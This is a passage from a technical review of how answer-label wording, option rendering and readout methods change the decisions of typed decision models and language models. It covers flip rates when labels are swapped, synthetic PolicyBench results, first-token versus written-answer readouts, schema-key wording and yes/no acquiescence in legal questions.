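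Laya's AUC shows a faint sign of this. Exchanging 0 and 1 lowers it from 0.942 to 0.924, while exchanging A and B lowers it only to 0.941. But balanced accuracy falls more with A/B (2.0 points) than with 0/1 (0.5 points). The flip rate for 0/1 is 2.7% on invoices, 5.7% on customer service, 6.3% on security and 11.3% on agent traces. The highest of these is still far below the 83.3% for yes/no on agent traces.

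Jev flips 2.1% of its decisions with 0/1, not much more than the 1.3% that can change between identical requests. Open-Jev flips less often with 0/1 than with any of the other six pairs. For Laya, the choice between 0/1 and A/B as the control changes the estimated effect of yes/no by only half a point, from 70.4 to 70.9. So 0/1 is a good control for two-option questions in these three models. The digits are not neutral when a number is a possible answer, as in the earlier example of the computer program.

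### Labels that are neutral for one model only

For Open-Jev, whether yes/no labels appear to raise or lower the flip rate depends on the control. Exchanging yes and no flips 15.9 percentage points more of its decisions than exchanging 0 and 1, but 6.5 points fewer than exchanging A and B, which flips 26.0%.

A single pair of random strings can be as misleading as A/B. Across the 15 pairs, the flip rate ranges from 2.0% to 31.6% for Open-Jev and from 3.2% to 13.3% for Laya. Jev's ranges from 1.7% to 2.4%, but across only five pairs. The average over many pairs is a safer baseline. Open-Jev's flip rate for yes/no is 19.5%, which is 7.8 points above its average for random strings but well within their range, so the evidence that yes/no has a special effect on this model is weak. Its flip rate for false/true is 47.8%, which is above that range.

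Rafe and Das instead replaced "no" and "yes" with digits or random strings, left the definitions where they were, and counted the decisions that changed. At most 2.8% of Jev's decisions changed. For Laya's English checkpoint, 22.8% changed with digits and 31.5% with random strings. For Kev-0.8B, a small open decision model built on Qwen3.5, 20.2% changed with random strings, compared with 14.3% when "no" and "yes" were swapped.

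These figures aren't comparable with flip rates from swapping the two labels within a pair. If a decision changes when 0/1 replaces no/yes, the old labels may have been influencing the model, or the new ones may be influencing it now. The random strings were also a single pair, and the spread on Open-Jev shows how much results can depend on the choice of pair.

### Do exchanged labels contradict the request?

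A request in which "yes" stands for an innocent explanation is arguably contradictory, because in ordinary English "yes" means agreement with the question's statement that the alert is malicious. A model that answers "yes" to a malicious alert may have understood the question and given little weight to an odd definition. A person filling in such a form in a hurry might do the same.

Tests with random strings can't show whether this objection is right. Exchanging "xg6a6" and "e97ce" creates no contradiction, so one would expect few flips either way. Azizi and colleagues accept that a reader could call a request with misleading labels under-specified, and they base their argument on requests without conflict.

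For this they built PolicyBench, a set of synthetic support tickets. A program generates each ticket from six attributes and computes the correct answer from them, so the answers contain no labelling errors. Of the seven policies, some have a single condition, some combine conditions with "and" or "or", and some contain a negation. Each policy appears only in the definition of one option and applies to half of the tickets.

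In the ordinary version, the option with the policy is labeled "escalate" and the other is labeled "hold", and both labels fit their definitions. With these labels, Laya's Typed-Decisions checkpoint is right on only 74.2% of the tickets, compared with 85.4% with "alpha" and "beta", 87.4% with 0/1 and 89.3% with A/B. Switching from the fitting labels to A/B raises accuracy by 15.1 points, with a 95% interval from 13.8 to 16.5. With only "escalate" and "hold" and no definitions, accuracy is 56.9%, so the labels themselves contain almost no information about the policies.

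Azizi and colleagues also sent each request with an empty ticket to see what Laya would answer without evidence. With "escalate" and "hold", 63.4% of its decisions on real tickets matched its empty-ticket answer, compared with 52.4% for A/B. A model that was always right would match its empty-ticket answer about half the time, because the policy applies to half of the tickets. The meaningful labels therefore seem to reduce the ticket's influence on the decision.

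| Model (accuracy, %) | Fitting labels | alpha/beta | A/B | Change when A and B swap | Misleading labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, Typed-Decisions | 74.2 | 85.4 | 89.3 | +0.2 | 83.6 |
| Laya, English | 79.1 | 83.6 | 86.9 | −0.6 | 53.0 |
| Laya, multilingual | 63.5 | 60.4 | 63.1 | 0.0 | 67.3 |
| VON | 85.2 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 0.0 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9 | 91.5 | 90.9 | +3.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 75.3 | 51.4 | +32.3 | 50.0 |
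| Mistral-7B | 72.3 | 85.8 | 87.7 | −2.9 | 86.7 |

Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B also do better with A/B than with fitting labels, by 12.0 and 15.3 points. So a label can lower accuracy even when the request contains no contradiction. This answers only part of the objection, because the loss on PolicyBench is much smaller than the effect of exchanging yes and no. It is still unknown how much of Laya's 70-point effect depends on the contradiction.

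### Exceptions on PolicyBench

The last column of the table shows the results when "hold" names the option with the policy. The Typed-Decisions checkpoint's accuracy rises from 74.2% to 83.6%, whereas it would fall to 25.8% if the checkpoint simply followed its labels. The English checkpoint's accuracy falls to 53.0%. It has almost stopped responding to the tickets, since 93.8% of its decisions are the same as with an empty ticket, so this fall isn't a reversal. Azizi and colleagues suggest that "escalate" and "hold" favour different answers under different policies. Their main result is the comparison between fitting labels and A/B, because it doesn't depend on the direction of the effect. They draw no conclusion from the multilingual checkpoint, which does poorly with any labels.

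With the labels A and B, Llama-3.1-8B chooses the same class for 98.6% of the tickets. Azizi and colleagues compare it to Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scores about 50% with every set of labels because it can't do the task. But Llama-3.1-8B evidently can, since it gets 75.3% right with "alpha" and "beta", and swapping A and B raises its accuracy with those labels by 32.3 points, to about 84%. A better explanation is that A and B are far from neutral for this model, and that in one of the two arrangements they determine its answer almost regardless of the ticket.

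### The trouble with "none of the above"

In the original version of PolicyBench, one definition stated the policy and the other was "none of the above applies". Swapping A and B changed the accuracy of Laya's Typed-Decisions checkpoint by 6.6 points and that of Qwen2.5-7B by 15.3. Azizi and colleagues then replaced "none of the above applies" with an explicit negation of the policy, so that both definitions were equally specific, and the changes shrank to 0.2 and 3.1 points. An experimenter who saw only the first result would normally take it as a preference for a letter or a place in the list. All the results in the table above come from the corrected version.

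They conclude that the original version had measured a preference for the more specific definition. That can't be the whole explanation, because such a preference would stay with the definition when the letters move. But it could make a small preference for a letter show up in the accuracy. If a model already chooses the policy option too often, putting its favoured letter on that option adds to the error, and putting the letter on the other option partly corrects it, so the two accuracies differ. If the model has no such tendency, the favoured letter causes about as many errors on either option, and the accuracies match. Equal accuracy after a swap is therefore weak evidence that the letters are neutral, and the flip rate is a better test.

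The wording of the definitions also affects the main comparison. After the wording was corrected, the gain from replacing fitting labels with A/B rose from 0.8 to 12.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 28.5 to 7.8 points for Laya's English checkpoint.

### Neutral labels in close decisions

Labels without an obvious meaning can matter more when the case itself doesn't clearly favour one answer. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an experiment by Takemoto that gave language models dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. The model chooses between two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", which kill different people. Using Llama-2-7B-chat on 50,000 scenarios, Oh and Demberg found almost the same moral preferences as Takemoto. Changing the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" changed the model's decisions, often reversing its preferences.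 Swapping "Case 1" and "Case 2" between the two outcomes also made a notable difference. The model's answers were partly random, but that randomness should mostly average out over so many scenarios.

Oh and Demberg also found that the original scenarios didn't distribute the characters evenly between the labels. Suppose choosing Case 1 saves the younger group in 60% of the scenarios. A model that always answers "Case 1" will then save the young more often than the old, and a researcher may mistake this label preference for a moral view. When they balanced the scenarios, some models no longer had significant preferences on several moral questions. In scenarios without a dilemma, accuracy stayed high across prompts, which suggests that labels had the most influence where the content left the answer open.

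Typed decision models have a similar weakness. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, asked Jev, Cloudflare's Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider to choose the funnier of two short texts, the more helpful of two replies and the better of two summaries. Each task had 1,500 pairs. The labels "1" and "2" simply named the two texts, so there was no written rule for them to override. They kept the texts in place and exchanged the numbers:

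| Model (choices that changed, %) | Humour | Helpfulness | Summaries | Identical request repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 14.7 | 11.7 | 12.5 | 1.7 to 3.2 |
| Clef Flash | 11.5 | 16.5 | 16.3 | 2.7 to 3.2 |
| Perplexity Decider | 11.5 | 9.4 | 10.9 | 0 to 0.1 |

If the model returns the same number both times, its choice has changed, because here the number refers to a different text the second time. For humour, Jev's flip rate and its net shift of 8.9 points towards "2" imply that it chose "2" both times on about 11.8% of the pairs and "1" both times on about 2.9%. Jev favoured "2" in all three tasks. Clef Flash favoured "1" for humour and helpfulness but "2" for summaries, so a fixed correction for one label wouldn't work across its tasks.

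Jev flipped only about 2% of its decisions when Sun and colleagues swapped 0 and 1. Their labels differ slightly from Agrawal and Mamidi's, but how close the decisions were probably matters more. Agrawal and Mamidi deliberately took half of their pairs from those on which human judges disagreed more. If a model gives two texts probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, even a slight preference for one label can change its choice.

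### Renaming options without exchanging them

Judged by accuracy on one test set, labels seem to hardly matter to Jev. On the 2,000 decisions of the Typed Decisions test set, Rafe and Das measured an accuracy of 73.6% with the original option names and 73.2% after replacing them with "o1", "o2" and so on, a difference of about eight decisions.

This test renamed the options without exchanging any names or definitions, and each definition kept its text and place. Because the original names had fitted their definitions, Jev could lose only the help they gave, which it evidently didn't need. A model that follows labels when they mean something and definitions when they don't could produce the same result. The benchmark also includes Score and Noul questions, but the renaming applied only to Choice questions, so part of the average probably comes from requests in which no name changed. Accuracy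 can also stay stable while decisions change, because new errors and new correct answers can cancel out.

This kind of renaming affects Laya very differently. Sun and colleagues replaced the original labels with the letters A, B, C and so on in 683 questions with three to sixteen options. This changed 52.4% of Laya's decisions and lowered its accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%. With "option 1", "option 2" and so on, accuracy was 25.9%. In some of these questions, such as the one about the computer program, the original label repeats the content of the definition. Laya may have been relying on the label, which the neutral letters removed.

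## What the model is shown and how its answer is read

A software library usually carries out two steps between a developer's request and the model's decision. The *rendering* writes the state, the question and the options into the text that the model receives. The *readout* turns the model's computation on that text into an answer. Either step could explain why Laya follows the word "yes" when the definition beside it means the opposite. The rendering may place the label where it affects the model more than the definition does, or the readout may depend too much on the label. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to change one step and keep the other fixed.

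### Two renderings of one option

Suppose a developer names an option "escalate" and defines it as "The customer has an Enterprise plan and wants a refund." In the published code of Laya and VON, Azizi and colleagues found that the two programs write such an option differently:

| System | Text that the encoder receives for the option |
|---|---|
| Laya | escalate: The customer has an Enterprise plan and wants a refund. |
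| VON | The customer has an Enterprise plan and wants a refund. |

VON's program uses the label only to look up the definition and, afterwards, to name the answer. The label reaches the model only if the developer left out the definition. According to Sun and colleagues, Open-Jev writes its options as Laya does, with the label, a colon and the definition.

TypeSafe has not published Jev's rendering, but the labels must reach Jev's model in some form. When Rafe and Das swapped "no" and "yes" without moving the definitions, about half of Jev's decisions changed. A rendering without labels would have produced the same text both times.

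### Four readouts

Laya and VON read a score at a *marker*. Their programs insert a special token into the text at each option, and the encoder produces a list of numbers for it, as for any other token. A trained function *f* turns the list at marker *i*, written $h_{m_i}$, into one score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$z_i = f(h_{m_i}), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

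Here τ is the temperature. The marker has no meaning of its own. Its numbers depend on the surrounding text, so the score can reflect the label, the definition and the state. Training determines how much each contributes.

An ordinary language model has no markers, but it can supply a *label log-probability*. The program writes a prompt π and asks how probable each label $o_i$ is as the next piece of text. Longer labels are at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Azizi and colleagues therefore divide the logarithm by the number of tokens in the label, $|o_i|$:

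$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\log P(o_i \mid \pi), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Suppose "hold" is a single token with a probability of 0.30, and "escalate" is two tokens with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.90. The whole word "escalate" has a probability of 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18, so without the length correction the answer would be read as "hold". The correction takes the square root of 0.18, because "escalate" has two tokens, and gives 0.42. The answer is then read as "escalate", whose share of the total is 0.42/(0.42 + 0.30), or 0.59.

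A *first-token* readout compares only the first token at which the labels differ, $o_i^{(1)}$:

$$\ell_i = \log P(o_i^{(1)} \mid \pi)$$

In the same example it compares 0.30 with 0.20 and chooses "hold". So two standard readouts can give opposite answers from the same probabilities.

The fourth readout lets the model write a reply, and the program then matches the reply to an option:

$$\hat{o} = \text{match}\big(\text{decode}(\pi), \{o_1, \ldots, o_k\}\big)$$

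This readout returns a decision without probabilities, and the decision depends partly on the matching rule. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes one such rule for questions with lettered answers. The program takes the first character of the reply if it is a valid letter, and otherwise searches backwards for a letter that stands alone. With ten options, A to J, this rule would count any reply that begins with "I think" as option I.

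### The dispute over the decision head

Typed decision models have a *decision head*, which turns the encoder's output into scores for the declared options. The first version of Sun and colleagues' paper was subtitled *A Constrained Decision Head Follows the Option Name, Not the Rubric Bound to It*. The later version's subtitle begins with *Typed Decision Models* and doesn't mention the head. Azizi and colleagues, who cite the first title, write that Sun and colleagues attributed the effect to the constrained decision head. They argue that the rendering causes it.

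The first title suggests this reading, but the paper's text supports it less. In the first version, Sun and colleagues write that the head's masked softmax makes the failure invisible to a type check, which is a claim about why nobody notices it. They say that the exchange exploits the polarity of the labels, and they compare their result to the same behaviour in eight ordinary language models, which have no such head. Azizi and colleagues describe the earlier paper as a study of Jev, although its strongest results come from Laya.

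Sun and colleagues do use the readout to explain why the effect is larger in Laya than in Open-Jev. Laya scores one marker per option. Open-Jev averages the encoder's numbers over all the tokens of the option, $T_i$, which include both the label and the definition:

$$z_i = f\left(\frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{t \in T_i} h_t\right)$$

In "yes: A human should inspect this run.", the label is one of about nine tokens, so its numbers make up about a ninth of the average. The first version calls this the "dilution account", and the later one calls it "one possible reason". According to both, nobody has tested it on other architectures.

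The published figures support this account only in part. On the 1,800 questions that both models answered, exchanging yes and no flipped 80.5% of Laya's decisions and 19.5% of Open-Jev's, as dilution would predict. But exchanging false and true flipped about 60.9% of Laya's (calculated from the published averages) and 47.8% of Open-Jev's, even though "false" and "true" are as short as "yes" and "no" and averaging should dilute them about equally. Open-Jev flips far more decisions than Laya with A/B, but fewer with 0/1. Averaging may not dilute a label much, because an encoder mixes information between tokens before the head computes the average, so the numbers for "inspect" can already depend on the word "yes".

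Sun and colleagues tested 1,668 questions without definitions, so averaging could not dilute the label with a long definition. Open-Jev's AUC was 0.786 with yes/no and 0.781 with false/true, so it can use these labels when they have no definitions attached. This fits the dilution explanation, but the questions differ from those in the main test, and the two models differ in their encoders and training.

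### Removing the label from Laya and adding it to VON

Azizi and colleagues began by sending VON one routing request under five sets of labels. It gave the same definition a probability of 0.9141 each time, and the five values matched to six decimal places. When they replaced both definitions with the same placeholder, it gave each option a probability of exactly 0.5.

This alone is weak evidence about the cause of the label effect, because VON and Laya also differ in their weights and training data. So the researchers changed the rendering within each system. In the three Laya checkpoints, they edited the expression that writes an option so that it wrote only the definition. In VON, they added the label before the definition. They left the weights, decision heads and temperatures unchanged and reran the 833 language questions and PolicyBench, their synthetic support tickets.

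| Model (accuracy, %) | Option text | Language tasks, fitting labels | Language tasks, exchanged | PolicyBench, fitting labels | PolicyBench, exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, Typed-Decisions | label and definition | 84.9 | 13.6 | 74.2 | 83.6 |
| Laya, Typed-Decisions | definition only | 80.7 | 80.7 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| Laya, English | label and definition | 86.7 | 12.4 | 79.1 | 53.0 |
| Laya, English | definition only | 83.1 | 83.1 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
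| Laya, multilingual | label and definition | 79.2 | 21.8 | 63.5 | 67.3 |
| Laya, multilingual | definition only | 75.0 | 75.0 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| VON | definition only | 85.1 | 85.1 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| VON | label and definition | 85.7 | 22.8 | 87.5 | 83.4 |

When the program drops the labels from the input, the Laya checkpoints give the same answers whatever the developer calls the options. This part of the result follows from the design, because requests that differ only in their labels become the same text. The equal accuracies therefore confirm only that the edit worked and that the labels had no other route into the model.

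The edited Typed-Decisions checkpoint is about as accurate without labels as it was with A and B, even though its developer trained it on the other rendering.

Adding the label to VON is the more demanding test, because nothing in the program forces the model to follow the label, and it can still answer from the definition as it did before. When the labels contradict the definitions, accuracy on the language tasks falls from 85.1% to 22.8%. A model that used only the labels would have scored about 14%. The format by itself does no harm, even though VON's own program never puts a label in front of a definition. In the same format, VON scores 85.7% with labels that fit the definitions and 85.1% with A and B.

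On PolicyBench, the new label has a much smaller effect on VON. Accuracy with exchanged labels is 83.4%, 1.8 points below VON's usual score without labels. With the letters A and B, it is 90.8%, 5.6 points above that score. A letter contains no information about the ticket, so the gain must come from something else in the changed text. The label may help the model keep the two options apart, but the experiment can't test this.

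Leaving out fitting labels lowers the three Laya checkpoints' results by 3.6 to 4.2 points on the language tasks, where the name of a class is a good clue to the answer. Without labels, a program also depends completely on the developer's definitions. In score questions, the developer cannot leave out the names and keep the definitions, because the text that names a level on the scale also defines it.

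### What the intervention leaves open

The experiment shows that a label can affect the decision only if it is in the model's input. Two programs that accept the same request can differ in whether they put the label there, without the developer knowing.

Laya and VON both score markers, and did so before and after the change, so the decision head may still matter: the experiment can't show whether a different readout would give a visible label less weight. Open-Jev would be the natural comparison, because it combines Laya's rendering with another way of scoring, but Azizi and colleagues didn't test it.

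Their evidence against blaming the typed decision head comes from ordinary language models. Qwen2.5-7B has no such head, but it also does better on PolicyBench with the labels A and B than with fitting labels, so the effect doesn't require one. Sun and colleagues later suggest only that the scoring method affects the size of the effect, which is compatible with this result.

VON's solution also doesn't work for a language model that answers with a label. VON can omit the labels because its program matches each marker to its option. If a language model has to write "hold" or "escalate", the prompt must pair each word with its definition. One could instead ask the model for the probability of each definition, but then the length and wording of the definitions would affect the scores.

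The intervention doesn't explain why the label outweighs the definition. Both the patched VON and the original Laya receive the label and the definition side by side, in a text that states which belongs to which and contains no instruction to prefer the shorter one.

### One language model, three readouts

Azizi and colleagues gave one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the PolicyBench tickets and read its answers in three ways. The results in the last two columns of the table come from the benchmark's original wording, in which one definition was only "none of the above applies".

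| Readout (accuracy, %) | Fitting labels | A/B | Exchanged | Fitting, original wording | Exchanged, original wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label log-probability | 78.9 | 90.9 | 83.5 | 75.1 | 50.1 |
| First token | 80.0 | 90.7 | 83.2 | 76.0 | 50.1 |
| Generated text | 93.0 | 95.1 | 79.3 | 92.8 | 84.9 |

The two scoring readouts differ by at most about a point everywhere. The first-token readout does not correct for length, so the length correction cannot be the source of the label effect.

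When the labels fit their definitions, the model's written reply is right on 93.0% of the tickets, 14.1 points more than the answer read from the label log-probabilities. Replacing these labels with A and B adds only 2.1 points to the accuracy of written replies, compared with 12.0 points when the answer is read from log-probabilities. Letting the model write its reply therefore recovers most of the accuracy lost to meaningful labels when those labels agree with the definitions.

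When the labels are exchanged, generated text loses its advantage over scoring. Its accuracy drops by 13.7 points to 79.3%, compared with 83.5% for scoring. In this comparison, writing an answer makes the model more vulnerable to a misleading label.

The results with the original wording had suggested the opposite. When the labels were exchanged, the scoring readouts fell to chance while generated text stayed at 84.9%, almost 35 points higher. A researcher with only those results would have recommended reading the written reply to fix the problem. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B showed the same kind of gap, with 50.0% for scoring and 74.0% for generated text. After the correction the gap shrank to 51.1% against 52.3%, although this model could hardly do the corrected task under any readout. Azizi and colleagues therefore don't claim that the effect depends on the readout. Their data do show that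 the readout changes the effect's size and even its direction, but this evidence comes from one competent model on one synthetic task.

With fitting labels, the first-token readout and the written reply start from the same prompt, but their accuracies differ by 13 points, so their answers must differ on at least 13% of the tickets. They would mostly agree if the model always began its reply with the label it gave the highest probability. The first-token readout evidently compares the labels at a point where the model would often have written something else.

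### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Researchers had documented this mismatch before typed decision models existed. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the first token with the written answer on six chat models, using 414 public opinion questions and the knowledge test MMLU. Each opinion question appeared with its options in ten different orders. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the first token and the written answer indicated different options on 66.2% of the opinion questions and 51.4% of the MMLU questions. For the version with 70 billion parameters, they differed on about 13% of each. For the three Mistral models, they differed on 9% to 15% of the MMLU questions.

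Some of the mismatches came from replies that opened with a word such as "Sure". Others came from refusals, because the first-token readout picks an option even when the model is about to decline to answer. On MMLU, the readout also understated the weaker models' accuracy. The smallest Llama 2 scored 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by its written answers.

In one test, they added a sample question to the prompt to show the format, and gave its answer as "C". Judged by its first token, the largest Llama 2 then chose C on about 85% of the real questions, compared with 32.1% when the prompt had no sample and asked for a letter at the start. Its written answers were spread more evenly over the options. The irrelevant label therefore shifted the first-token answers far more than the written ones.

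*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) distinguishes two failures. In "misalignment", the reply starts with words that are not a label, so the labels are compared using only the little probability that remains. In "misinterpretation", the first token looks like a label but isn't one, like the "A" in "A possible answer could be C". A program that takes the first letter of the written reply makes the same mistake, so the reliability of answers read from generated text depends on the matching rule.

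Rescaling the probabilities hides misalignment. If "yes" has a probability of 0.003, "no" has 0.001 and the model puts the remaining 0.996 on other words, the rescaled values are 0.75 and 0.25, the same as in the earlier example with 0.30 and 0.10. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* therefore defines confidence both with and without rescaling. It adds that neither version measures how probable the final answer is when a model reasons in writing first. The written reasoning changes the probabilities of the labels before the model states its answer.

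*Agree to Disagree?* (2025) shows formally that the readouts can also disagree by chance. If a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, a scoring readout always returns A, but sampling the reply from these probabilities returns B four times in ten. Wang and colleagues avoided this by always taking the most probable next token, so sampling can't explain their main results.

Written answers may also depend less on the labels than first-token answers do. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that they were more robust to changes in the prompt. But the two were about equally robust in a Mistral model, the only model whose first tokens matched its written answers. This suggests that writing out an answer doesn't by itself make a model more robust. The first token may just be a poor measure of the answer in models that don't start their replies with the answer.

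In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten open models predict how people with given characteristics would answer political questions in the United States and Germany. They collected 32 million answers using eight procedures. They presented each question in four versions, with the options as words, such as "Clinton" and "Trump", or with letters, and in the original or reversed order. They then measured how well the answers agreed across the versions, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

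| Procedure (agreement) | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First token, only valid options allowed | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| First token after "My answer is" | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Written choice, only valid options allowed | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free text, which the same model then classifies | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

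In the larger models, written choices are much more stable than first-token answers. Written choices restricted to valid options are almost as stable as free text, so the restriction is not what makes answers unstable. This bears on the dispute over the "constrained" decision head, since a readout can exclude every invalid answer and still be fairly stable.

In the three surveys about voting, the restricted written choice also matched people's real answers significantly better than first-token probabilities did, so the stability doesn't come from models repeating one answer regardless of the person either. But the agreement figures mix the effects of new labels and a new order, so they don't show how much of the instability the labels cause. Ahnert and colleagues also left out results with more than 10% invalid answers, which the first-token procedures produce more often, so the figures for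 those procedures may come from their better runs. The questions had no written definitions that a label could contradict.

### Names in the output format

For the restricted written choice, the model fills in a small JSON record containing a field name, or *key*, followed by the chosen option. In Ahnert and colleagues' study, the key is "answer_option". The program enforces this format by *constrained decoding*. At each step, it sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the rest, much as a typed decision model does with undeclared options. Because the key comes before the answer, it is part of the text from which the model predicts the answer.

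Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, tested whether the wording of a key matters. Seven open models solved maths problems and returned a record with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. The key for the reasoning field was either the neutral "steps" or the instruction "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". Le kept the structure of the record the same and put the instruction in the prompt's description of the format, in the key that the program forces the model to write, in both places, or in neither.

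| Model (accuracy on GSM8K, %) | Neither | Forced key only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3 | 89.1 | 84.2 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5 | 48.5 | 63.5 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4 | 69.8 | 77.0 | 76.7 |

GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems. Changing the forced key alone raised accuracy in five of the seven models and lowered it in two, and all seven intervals exclude zero. Le also measures whether the two placements simply add up:

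$$\Delta_{\text{int}} = R_{\text{both}} - R_{\text{prompt}} - R_{\text{key}} + R_{\text{neither}}$$

The forced key lowers Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 12.1 points and the prompt raises it by 3.0, so if the effects added, the two together would give about 51.4%. The measured accuracy is 68.5%, 17.1 points higher. Perhaps the forced key hurts this model because the prompt gives the field another name, and the conflict disappears when both use the same words. But Qwen2.5-7B does best when the names conflict, so this explanation can't hold for every model.

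The evidence is weaker on Math500, a harder set, where only two of the key's seven effects are distinguishable from zero. The result can also depend on how the program generates the text. The long key raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on GSM8K by 6.4 points when the program chose the most probable token at every step, but lowered it by 13.4 points on average when the program sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.8.

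Unlike an option label, Le's long key is an instruction, so a model that acts on it doesn't disobey anything the developer wrote elsewhere, whereas a model that follows an exchanged "yes" does. Le also didn't vary the names of the permitted answers, which are the direct counterpart of option labels. Because Le ran the models only with constrained decoding, the experiment can't show whether the constraint contributes to the effect. It does show that, in ordinary language models that write out their answers, a name developers treat as part of the format can act as part of the prompt.

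## Yes and no as answer words in ordinary questions

Many requests don't define the answer words. A program may send a model the question "Is this clause valid?" and accept "yes" or "no". The question gives the two words their meaning, so they can't contradict a definition as they did in the label exchanges. But the wording of the question can still change the model's answer. Researchers measure this by asking about the same case in several ways.

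Four tendencies can distort the answers. *Acquiescence* is agreeing with whatever statement the question contains. *Sycophancy* is siding with the user's opinion. A model can also prefer the word "no", or it can overlook a negation. Suppose a clause is valid, but the user has said that it is void. A model with just one of these tendencies, in its most extreme form, would answer like this:

| Question | Correct | Acquiescence | Sycophancy | Preference for "no" | Overlooked negation |
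|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this clause valid? | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Is this clause void? | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Is it false that this clause is valid? | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

One wording is not enough to tell these causes apart, because a wrong "no" to the first question could come from sycophancy or from a preference for "no". Even all three questions together can't distinguish acquiescence from a preference for the word "yes".

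### Legal questions in three languages

In surveys, people tend to agree with the statements they are asked about, and estimates put the effect at around 10%. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether language models do the same. Braun gave five models nine tasks on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Some tasks were legal, such as deciding whether a contract clause is void, and others were linguistic, such as deciding whether a sentence is a definition.

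Each question had five wordings. The neutral one offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void". The others asked for "yes" or "no" after "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree...?" or "Do you disagree...?". An acquiescent model would say "yes" to the second and third wordings more often than it chose "Valid" for the neutral one.

The English results were the opposite. Replacing the neutral options with a plain yes/no question raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. When the question was "Do you disagree", "no" meant that the clause was valid, but four of the five models still answered "no" more often than they had chosen the negative option in the neutral wording. Braun concludes that the models prefer the word "no" regardless of its meaning.

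The first result is clear, but the conclusion depends on a questionable comparison. Since "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means "valid", one should compare it with the number of "valid" answers in the neutral wording. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option, such as "valid", 2,915 times in the neutral wording, but said "no" to the "disagree" questions only 1,390 times. By this comparison, "no" was too rare in all five models. The pattern is easier to see in the share of questions on which each model rejected the first option, calculated here from Braun's counts for the 3,394 English questions:

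| Model (first option rejected, %) | Neutral | "No" to plain question | "No" to "Do you agree" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.1 | 41.0 | 32.9 | 59.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 20.3 | 61.5 | 58.3 | 78.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 12.1 | 29.3 | 24.7 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47.9 | 62.8 | 62.0 | 92.1 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 63.2 | 58.3 | 56.5 |

All five models rejected the first option more often in every yes/no wording than in the neutral one. The wordings in the last two columns require the same judgement but swap the answer words, so a consistent model would have the same figure in both. Four of the models leaned towards "yes", rejecting the option 20 to 30 points more often when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". GPT-4o leaned slightly towards "no".

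A preference for the word "no" therefore can't explain the English results. A preference for a verdict, namely a reluctance to confirm what the question names, fits the first three yes/no figures better but doesn't explain the gap between the last two columns. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma may have answered some "disagree" questions as if they were "agree" questions. That can't explain the results for Llama-3.3-70B, which said "yes" to 38.0% of the "agree" questions and 92.1% of the "disagree" questions. The neutral wording may not be a fair baseline either, because it always listed the same option first and some models may have favoured whichever option came first.

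Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. With the plain yes/no question, the change in the number of negative answers ranged from −24% to +220% in German and from −29% to +536% in Polish. Braun tested each of these languages on only one task, so the difference from English may come from the tasks rather than the languages.

A shift towards "no" can raise or lower accuracy. On one task about confidentiality agreements, Mistral wrongly said that the first option applied in 40 cases under the neutral wording, so answering "no" more often raised its accuracy. On a task about non-compete clauses, Llama-3.3-70B made only 9 such errors under the neutral wording, and answering "no" more often lowered its accuracy.

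Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* that many models say "yes" more often when a question contains an expression that seeks agreement. Braun's data fit this, since all five models said "no" to fewer English questions with "Don't you agree" than with "Do you agree". Such expressions also hint at the user's opinion, so the extra "yes" answers could come from acquiescence or sycophancy. Takayama and colleagues found the models particularly inconsistent when a word in the question was replaced with its opposite, such as "valid" with "void".

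### When "no" also means doing nothing

A preference for the word "no" is hard to recognise in questions about whether to act, because "no" usually means leaving things as they are. If a model answers "no" to "Should I report my colleague?", the answer may reflect caution about acting or a preference for the word. Asking "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" can separate the two, because "no" now means reporting the colleague.

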